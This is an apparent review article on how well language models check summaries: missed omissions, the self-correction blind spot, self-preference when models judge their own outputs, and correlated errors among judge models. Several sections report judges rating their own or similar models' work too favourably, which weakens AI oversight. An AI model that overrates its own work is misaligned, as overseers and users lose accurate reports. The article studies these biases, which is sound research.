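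Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 97 percent, but the lowest accuracy on omissions, at 86 percent. The other six judges scored between 92 and 95 percent on omissions. Sonnet 4.5 also came last on omissions in a smaller test where a different model had written the flawed answers, although the judges' scores were close together.

The ranking changed on a set of 30 harder omission pairs. Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.7 percent, slightly ahead of the last-placed judge, and five of the seven judges scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. To make these pairs harder, the researchers had a model add a small flaw to the complete answer and some correct extra statements to the incomplete one. A judge that chose the incomplete answer may therefore have noticed the omission but decided that the extra material outweighed it.

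The judges had no source document, so they had to know from their training that a condition was missing. The result is a good reason not to choose a reviewer by its overall score, but it doesn't show which model would find the parking decision when given the minutes.

### Giving the reviewer something to look for

Fox and colleagues tried to improve omission detection by changing the wording, taking votes and automatically searching for better instructions. Most of these changes made the judge flag more or fewer notes without making it better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of facts helped. Their pipeline first extracts the facts from the transcript alone, then checks whether the note contains each one. For the council, one check would be whether the summary mentions that a resident's parking permit will cost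 £55 a year from June.

The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the clean ones. The automatic search eventually produced a single prompt that followed the same procedure and flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent, respectively, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both methods missed most of the omissions. They failed completely when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when the physical examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

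A list of facts doesn't show which ones matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) addresses this by training a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The detector learns which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, then flags sentences of that kind that are missing from a new summary. Two clinicians reviewed its findings for 25 hospital admissions. It found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. These counts cover only confirmed findings, so they don't show how many false alarms each method raised.

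Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for an omission by changing the source instead of searching the summary. Their method uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary's words. If X is the source and S a summary of T tokens, s₁ to s_T, the average log-probability of the summary is:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The researchers replace one fact in the source to get an altered version X′ and calculate the difference:

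Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose someone changes the new permit price in the minutes from £55 to £60. A summary that gives the price as £55 becomes less probable, so Δ is large. A summary that never mentions permits should hardly change in probability, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary of each pair contained a particular fact. The method gave the incomplete summary the stronger omission signal in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The best method that judged the text directly identified the incomplete summary in 64 percent. However, the omission method also responds to rewording of the fact, and subtracting that response lowered its success rate to between 59 and 62 percent. It also tests only the fact it is given, so a person or another program still has to flag the permit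 price as possibly important.

### Telling the reviewer to verify

Some errors go unreported because the reviewer was never told to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and left the evidence against each error in the paper. In one example, the increase in speed is 2.5-fold in the introduction but still 2.25-fold in the results.

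Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. They reported 12.1 percent of the errors when asked only for a review, and 22.2 percent when also told to verify the paper's claims, for instance by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results. The added instruction evidently helped them find some errors they had not been looking for, but they still missed 78 percent.

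Alharbi does not report how many false alarms the instruction produced, which matters because detection and false alarms can rise together. In Fox and colleagues' results on the physician-labelled texts, telling a judge to check completeness as well as correctness raised detection from 87.8 to 96.8 percent, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8 to 72.9 percent. The judge flagged more texts of both kinds and was no better at distinguishing sound texts from faulty ones. Alharbi counted an error as detected only if the review identified its location and nature, so vague complaints could not have raised the score, but a longer list of specific ones could have.

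These two models found fewer errors and gave the papers higher marks when they received the papers' figures along with the text. Both models are old, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Reasons a model may miss its own error

Suppose the model that wrote "24 April" checks its summary and misses the error. It may lack the necessary knowledge or skill, since a model that loses track of dates in long documents while writing will probably also do so while checking. It may also be anchored on the drafting conversation, where its earlier outline gives the date as 24 April. Or it may treat the text as its own and accept a sentence it would question in someone else's.

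Each cause has a different remedy. A more capable model may have the missing skill, and a new session removes the outline. If the model is lenient because it treats the text as its own, presenting the text as someone else's might be enough, even with the same model.

Researchers can test the effect of ownership because a chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user, the model or a tool. They can put exactly the same words under different markers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed wrong statements either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then measured how often the model reached the right final answer. Some errors were as simple as giving the sum of 1 and 1 as 3, while others were in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as:

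blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning. At that average, a model that overcame 60 of 100 errors in a user's messages would overcome only about 21 of the same 100 errors in its own answers.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models are mostly polished text, and very few include a correction partway through. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could correct themselves but rarely did. Reasoning models, whose training material is full of corrections, had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers.

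The 64.5 percent figure does not estimate how many errors a self-check misses, because when the error was in the model's own answer, the model was only left to continue writing, whereas a same-session review asks it to check. The errors were also planted. In a separate test, Tsui used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case attributing them to someone else would not help.

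### The same error under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim into a model's reasoning about a mathematics or logic problem. Every version of the test included a request to check, and some also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry from a memory store. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In ten combinations, at least one of these outside labels raised that rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87 percent of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry.

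Repeating the claim changed its label and also showed the model which statement to examine. In a control experiment with one model, setting the claim apart without saying where it came from produced part of the improvement, and adding the label produced more. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models. One, gpt-oss-20B, already named the error 77 percent of the time in its own reasoning, and no label raised that rate significantly. The other improved clearly only with the memory label.

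Final answers did not become more accurate. The models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In a summarization pipeline, that omission matters if the reviewer's only job is to list faults for the generator.

A model's confidence in a text also depends on whether the text is marked as its own or a user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the possible answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When an answer appeared as the model's own, the models' average confidence in it was 16 to 27 percentage points higher than when the same answer came from a user, depending on the measure used. Confidence also matched accuracy less well.

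Telling a model who wrote a text seems to matter much less than where the text appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated code and other actions more favourably when these appeared in their own earlier turn. They also found that explicitly stating authorship had little effect by itself, and that more reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes a pilot test in which models decided whether to accept good corrections to "a draft you wrote" or to the same draft labelled as another model's. The pilot was inconclusive, partly because the models had not written the draft.

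A wrong draft can still mislead a model when it is labelled as someone else's. In an experiment from *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models answered questions from supplied evidence after seeing a wrong draft answer. Each model was given only questions it could answer correctly by itself. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer 27 percent of the time when the draft was attributed to a teammate, 25 percent when it was attributed to an unverified tool and 28 percent when it had no label. Without a draft, it got only 2 percent wrong. With an added note that the evidence took precedence, the rate was still 25 percent. A newer model, Kimi K2.6, was misled in only 4 to 9 percent of cases.

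These results suggest that reviewing a summary in the same session that produced it carries a risk that a new session can avoid. In a new session, the model receives the draft as pasted text rather than as its own turn. The reviewers in SummQ work this way. But any reviewer, including a model from another company, has to read the draft and may adopt its mistakes.

The practical benefit of a new session may also be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted errors in code, documents and presentation scripts, and found that a fresh-session review was not significantly better than a single same-session review. In every condition, the reviewer found at most 50 percent of the factual errors and at most 20 percent of the missing-content errors.

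### Revision without detection

Strictly speaking, revision can fix an error that has not been detected. Saunders and colleagues improved summaries through direct revision, without any critique. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment also reached correct answers without naming the error.

Such repairs can damage correct claims, because the generator isn't told which parts to leave alone. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims and two are wrong. If a rewrite repairs half of the wrong claims and damages 5 percent of the right ones, it removes one error and introduces about two. If a reviewer locates the two errors, the generator can leave the other 38 claims unchanged. Locating errors seems to be harder than repairing them. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research by Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair an error when told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

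Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed either. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* reports that, in a pilot, models accepted only 44 percent of good corrections to drafts labelled as their own. In about half of all rejections, the models said that another edit had already dealt with the problem, so they were not always ignoring a valid complaint.

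Much of the doubt about self-correction goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023). Huang and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems without any outside information. The second answers were often no better than the first and sometimes worse. Self-correction looked more successful when researchers told the model whether its answer was right, but a system in ordinary use rarely has that information.

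*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) reviewed the research that followed. It found that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback, and that models can also learn it from large amounts of training data. It found no convincing success for models that relied only on their own prompted feedback, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It also criticized many studies for using experiments that could not answer their research questions. The models in both papers are now old, and Tsui's results for reasoning models suggest that training has since removed part of the weakness.

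### The source as external feedback

A model reviewing a summary can compare it with the source, whereas a model reviewing its answer to a reasoning problem usually has only more of its own reasoning to compare it with. If a summary of a meeting gives the wrong date, the minutes still contain the correct one, and the check only requires comparing two short statements. On this view, the findings of Huang and colleagues do not carry over to summarization when the reviewer has the document, because the document provides the external information that their models lacked. The strong results of judges on added and altered content in clinical notes fit this view.

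The opposing view is that a source document provides evidence but no feedback. A failed software test signals an error, but the minutes give no signal when a summary contradicts them. The reviewing model has to choose a claim, find the relevant passage and interpret it, and it can go wrong at each step. Having the minutes in its context did not stop the generator from wrongly writing "24 April". A wrong draft misled GPT-4o-mini even though it had the evidence it needed, and the reviewers in Alharbi's test overlooked contradictory figures in the papers.

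Which view fits better depends on the kind of error. For a wrong date or sum, the source comes close to external feedback, provided the reviewer compares that detail with the right passage. For an invented cause, the reviewer must establish that the minutes never mention fares, but can at least search for that word. The summary contains no such word for the omitted parking decision, so the source becomes useful only after someone has turned it into questions about individual facts. Consistent with this, *SummIt* found that adding extracted facts raised the faithfulness scores of first drafts, even though the generator already had the articles.

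## Whether models favour summaries they wrote

Wang and colleagues criticized self-verification for biases as well as missed errors. A biased reviewer could notice every fault in a draft and still mark it too highly, or choose it over a better one. Self-preference, meaning favour that a model's own text hasn't earned, is hard to measure because a model can give its own work a high mark for several other reasons.

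### Four explanations for a high mark

Suppose a model compares two summaries of the council minutes and picks the one it wrote. That summary may be the better one, and researchers need an independent judgement of both summaries to rule this out.

If the model marks only its own summary and gives it 5 out of 5, it may be lenient and give most summaries a 5. We could check this by having it mark other models' summaries too.

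The model may also have missed that the library closes on 14 April, not 24 April. If it would miss the same mistake in another model's summary, the high mark is not due to authorship. Testing this requires an equally flawed summary by another model.

A model shows self-preference if it still favours its own summaries after researchers have ruled out better quality, leniency and missed errors as explanations. The model might recognize its own writing and favour it, or it might favour short sentences and also tend to write them. In the second case, it would favour another model's summaries just as much if they were written the same way.

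### Recognition and preference in news summaries

The best-known evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles from XSUM, where a summary is a single sentence, and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few short highlights. The articles came with summaries written by people, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 also summarized them.

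Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and one from another source, without being told who had written them. In one test it had to say which summary it preferred, and in another which it had written. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer. They asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because the order had a large effect. Swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and Llama 2's in 89 percent.

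GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. Its average preference for them was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The evidence that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 favour their own summaries is weak, although the paper attributes self-preference to all three models. Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both collections. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 on XSUM and 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail, where it leaned towards summaries from other sources.

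To find out whether recognition leads to preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The training used pairs of summaries from 500 articles and taught the models to identify their own. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Its preference score rose from 0.43 to 0.97, although the training had never asked which summary was better. Both scores also rose on XSUM, which this training had not used. (The paper reports recognition above 90 percent for Llama 2 as well, but that model's average scores in the appendix stay below 0.8.)

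Across models and training runs, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, with the two scores lying close to a straight line. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers took this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

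Another explanation is that a model trained on one question may carry its answer over to the other, because the two questions have similar wording and the answer to each is "1" or "2". The results from training on unrelated tasks suggest this. After GPT-3.5 had learned to choose the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, its recognition score on that collection was 0.17 and its preference score was 0.19, probably because it was still choosing the longer summary whichever question it received.

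In another experiment, each summary carried a label naming its source. With correct labels, GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73. When the labels were swapped, it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 now favoured the summaries labelled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made little difference (0.94 against 0.89). The labels apparently had more influence where GPT-4's preference was weaker.

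The study's main weakness, which Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, is that it had no independent judgment of which summaries were better. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three models, so much of its 0.91 may reflect better summaries. Their indirect evidence of bias is that when two models compared their summaries, the scores they gave their own added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 favours its own summary with a probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 favours its own with 0.5 for the same pair, at least one of them is overrating its own summary, but the sum doesn't show which one or why.

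All three models showed their strongest preference when the rival summary came from a person. This may reflect a general preference for machine-written text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human and machine summaries of about 100 words each. The models rarely chose the human summary, even when the alternative came from a different and much smaller model. A model that picks its own summary over a person's may therefore be showing a preference it would have for any machine's summary. Fang and colleagues also had no independent quality ratings, so some of the human summaries may have been worse.

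### Earned and unearned credit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook uncertainty for favouritism. A model tends to give worse answers to questions that are hard for it. Answers to those questions are probably also hard for it to judge, so it may choose its own almost at random.

Their method first separates a judge's deserved votes for its own output from its undeserved ones. A judge J compares its own output with a reference output that another source wrote for the same input. Let v(J) be the probability that J votes for its own output. An outside verdict, such as an answer key or a panel of other models, establishes which output is better.

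Three averages summarize the judge's behaviour:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which J's output really is better.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is J's average vote for itself in those comparisons. This credit is earned.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is J's average vote for itself when its output is worse. This credit is unearned.

The judge's overall bias is the difference between the votes it gives itself and the votes it deserves:

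Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Suppose a judge's own summary is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. On average, the judge gives its summary 90 percent of the vote when it is better and 45 percent when it is worse. Its summaries therefore get 72 percent of the vote overall, though they are better only 60 percent of the time. The bias is the difference, 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. The first term is the 18 points of unearned credit for worse summaries, and the second is the 6 points lost when better summaries get less than the full vote.

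A judge that decided by coin toss would have an ILSP of 50 percent despite having no bias, so ILSP is not a reliable measure of harmful bias, although earlier work treated it as one.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. Whenever J's output loses to the reference, they look for another model, K, whose output for the same input also loses to that reference. J then compares K's output with the reference. J wrote neither text, so self-preference can't affect the vote, but the question is as hard as before. If v(K) is the probability that J votes for K's output, the difference between the two votes is:

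Δ = v(J) − v(K)

The corrected self-preference is the average of this difference over all matched cases. Suppose the reference summary of the council meeting is accurate, while J and K both wrongly give the closing date as 24 April. If J gives its own summary 45 percent of the vote and K's summary 44 percent, authorship adds only one point, and J is just bad at spotting the wrong date. If J gives K's summary 20 percent instead, it favours its own summary by 25 points over an equally flawed one.

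The researchers reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, they attributed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The judges' uncertainty also depended more on the question than on who wrote the answer. Judges that were unsure about their own inferior outputs tended to be just as unsure about the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85.

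The 89.6 percent figure appears to be an average of percentage reductions rather than a share of a total, with any corrected value below zero counted as a reduction of more than 100 percent. It matches the average of the paper's main results without the four for summarization. Including those would raise it to about 93.5 percent.

### Corrected results for summaries

Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summarization comparisons on the same two collections. The table covers only cases where the judge's own summary was worse than the reference. The votes for other models' summaries can be calculated by subtraction.

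| Judge and collection | Vote for its own inferior summary | Vote for other models' inferior summaries | Difference in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |

Before the correction, the judges gave their own inferior summaries about half of the vote, the share expected by chance. After it, every value is negative, which means the judges gave other models' inferior summaries a larger share of the vote than they gave their own.

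GPT-4 may have given the substitutes more credit than its own summaries because they were better, not because it is biased against itself. The substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. The matching ensured that both summaries were worse than the reference, but not that they were worse by the same amount. If the newer models' summaries were slightly worse and GPT-4's were much worse, that difference would justify the extra credit and could hide a modest self-preference. The researchers tried stricter ways of matching and got similar results, but only on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions.

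The quality verdicts are another weak point. GPT-5 judged which summary was better, using instructions the researchers had tuned against a small set of human judgments. GPT-5 and GPT-4 come from the same company and may have similar preferences. If so, GPT-5 may have wrongly rated some of GPT-4's summaries above the reference, and the control would have left them out. The samples are also small, and both judges are now old.

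On other tasks, some self-preference remained after the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 23.3 points, and Qwen2.5 72B by 19.3. The remaining bias was 9 to 12 points on questions about truthfulness and 3 to 8 points on translation. Larger models tended to show more bias, and asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably reduce it. Self-preference therefore seems to occur in some settings, but the best-controlled test on news summaries found no sign of it.

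Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed success. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered a small Llama model's internal activity as it judged XSUM summaries. This reversed up to 97 percent of the model's unjustified votes for its own summaries, but the most effective versions also reversed 47 to 93 percent of its justified votes.

### Marks for a single text

A reviewer usually has only one draft to assess, so comparisons between two summaries are an imperfect guide to how models review. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, studied how models score summaries one at a time. Their benchmark has 150 documents, including news articles, medical papers, government reports and meeting records, in English and Chinese. Four models both wrote summaries and scored them for faithfulness,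 completeness and conciseness.

The researchers measured self-evaluation bias as a model's average score for its own summaries minus the average score the other models gave those summaries. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own, so not every model favoured the summaries it wrote.

Differences in quality can't explain these gaps, because all the scores concern the same texts, but differences in how leniently the models score can. If Claude gave everyone's summaries high scores, it would appear to overrate its own, and a strict Llama would appear to underrate its own. People had also assessed every summary in the benchmark, but Min and colleagues did not use those assessments to calculate the bias.

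Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate leniency from self-preference. Their judges check an output against yes-or-no criteria, much as a reviewer might work through a checklist. For each judge, the researchers calculate the overestimation rate O(J, G), which is the share of criteria failed by model G that judge J wrongly marks as met. They then compare the judge's rate for itself with its average rate for unrelated models:

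ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. In a test of following simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were above it by a statistically significant amount. In a programming test, where judges predicted whether code would pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 predicted 97 percent of the results correctly overall, so it must rarely have passed other models' failing code, and even a moderate error rate on its own code could produce a very high ratio.

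The programming result may not be favouritism, because GPT-5 could misunderstand a task in the same way when writing the code and when checking it. The ratio accounts for leniency, but it can't distinguish self-preference from such a repeated misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues showed that difficult code doesn't fully explain GPT-5's high ratio. When they sorted the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups.

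They also tested the judges on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Compared with a majority vote of five other models, and after adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high. Llama judges were stricter with themselves than with other models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. If summaries follow the same pattern, a model reviewing its own draft is likely to be more biased about style than about facts such as dates.

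Judges favoured their own outputs much more when choosing between two outputs than when assessing each one individually. A panel of judges from different model families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

A study of more recent models gives a further clue about the cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections individually on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote no text of their own, their writing style could not influence the ratings.

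Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. However, labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by an average of 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. For research proposals, the same change raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

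These effects are larger than Khullar and colleagues' results would suggest. They found that stating authorship had little effect by itself, but their models rated code and other actions, whereas a set of story ingredients has no answer key. A label may matter more when the judge has less evidence. Checking a summary against its source falls between these cases, because a date is either right or wrong but the importance of an omission is a matter of opinion.

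### Self-preference in a review pipeline

In many pipelines, self-preference has little chance to affect which summary is chosen. In the Expert-Editor framework, an agent chooses between two versions of a summary, but the same model apparently wrote both. In the standard version of SummQ, the generators vote on drafts that all come from GPT-4o, so a preference for GPT-4o's writing can't favour one draft over another. Such a preference could affect the result in a team that mixes models, or when someone uses GPT-4o to compare the pipeline's summaries with a competitor's.

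A reviewer with a single draft has nothing to compare it with, so self-preference would have to appear as a higher score or a shorter list of faults. The reviewer would also find it harder to recognise the draft as its own. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time, the models recognised their own work less accurately. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it usually denied having written a summary even when it had.

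A model that reviews its summary in the same session can tell from the conversation that it wrote the draft, without having to recognize its own style. Chae and colleagues' findings suggest that this information could raise the score. A new session removes that cue, as long as the instructions don't name the author.

A slightly inflated score matters most near a passing mark. LLM-ReSum accepts a draft once every score reaches 4 out of 5, so slight inflation could pass a draft that should have fallen just short, but not one that deserved a 2 for coverage. In a pipeline with no passing mark, where the generator acts only on the reviewer's written comments, an inflated score has no effect unless the reviewer also leaves out a criticism.

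Self-preference can't explain an error the reviewer would miss in anyone's work. In *AbsenceBench*, models overlooked missing lines in poems they had not written. Replacing the reviewer with an unrelated model would remove any self-preference, but it would help with an omission such as the parking decision only if the new model noticed it.

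## Why different models overlook the same errors

Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 errors, and two reviewer models each find 60. If the second model also found 60 percent of the 40 errors that the first one missed, it would add 24, for a total of 84. It will probably add fewer, because those 40 may be unusually hard to find, or of a kind that both models tend to overlook. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how many of those 40 it finds, which can't be determined from its overall recall.

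### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Let m₁ and m₂ be the reviewers' miss rates, meaning the share of errors that each fails to find, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss the error if their misses are independent. The second comes from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, the covariance of the two reviewers' results is P(both miss) − m₁m₂. Correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which are √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

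In the example, both miss rates are 0.4, so the first term is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24:

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Errors at least one catches | Added by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 84 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 72 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer finds only 12 of the 40 errors that the first one missed, a recall of 30 percent, which is half its overall recall.

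The same formula applies to a generator and its reviewer. Suppose each misreads 10 of every 100 facts in a document, and the reviewer passes an error whenever it has misread the same fact. If their misreadings are independent, on average one of the generator's 10 errors survives the review. If their misreadings have a correlation of 0.5, between five and six survive on average, so a reviewer that reads 90 percent of facts correctly catches fewer than half of the generator's errors.

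Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose two reviewers check summaries that contain 100 errors. Half are easy, such as wrong dates, and each reviewer catches 90 percent of them. The other half are hard, such as omissions, and each reviewer catches 30 percent. Each reviewer finds 60 errors overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss about 25 of the same errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.375. Replacing one reviewer would help only if the hard errors were easier for the new one. If the correlation came from similar training instead, a model with different training might help.

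### Models that share wrong answers

The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. Most of the models came from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

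More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Replacing a reviewer with a more accurate model from another company may therefore improve accuracy but sacrifice some independence.

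This agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong together and is not the ρ in the formula. It is still relevant to whether a reviewer will accept a generator's error. If the reviewer also gets 24 April from the council minutes, it will accept the date in the summary. If it gets 4 April, it will notice a discrepancy, although its correction will be wrong too.

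Shared mistakes also distort scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked other models against its answers, the less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own developer. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low. This marking only compared answers, so a preference for familiar writing could not have affected it.

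Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when judges graded free-text answers. They measured the similarity of two models as:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Observed agreement has to be corrected for expected agreement because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right, and so agree, on 81 percent of questions.

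Nine judges then graded answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51 percent against 41). Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to favour candidates like themselves. But they measured similarity by shared answers, so the same pattern would appear if judges accepted wrong answers because they would have given the same ones.

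In a separate analysis of 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

### Judges from different companies

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test that is closer to checking a summary. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A reviewer makes much the same decision when it compares a claim with a passage. The correct label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

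Each of the nine models was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges:

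effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges to the panel could not raise the effective number of judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. This formula measures what a panel gains by averaging votes. The joint-miss formula better fits a pipeline where one reviewer's complaint is enough to trigger a revision. With a correlation of 0.39, the two reviewers in the opening example would together catch about 75 errors instead of 84.

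Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because many of the text pairs were ambiguous. Only 179 pairs had a label that at least 80 percent of people agreed on. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because even on those clearer pairs, Kohli found that the judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

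More recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, nearly eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

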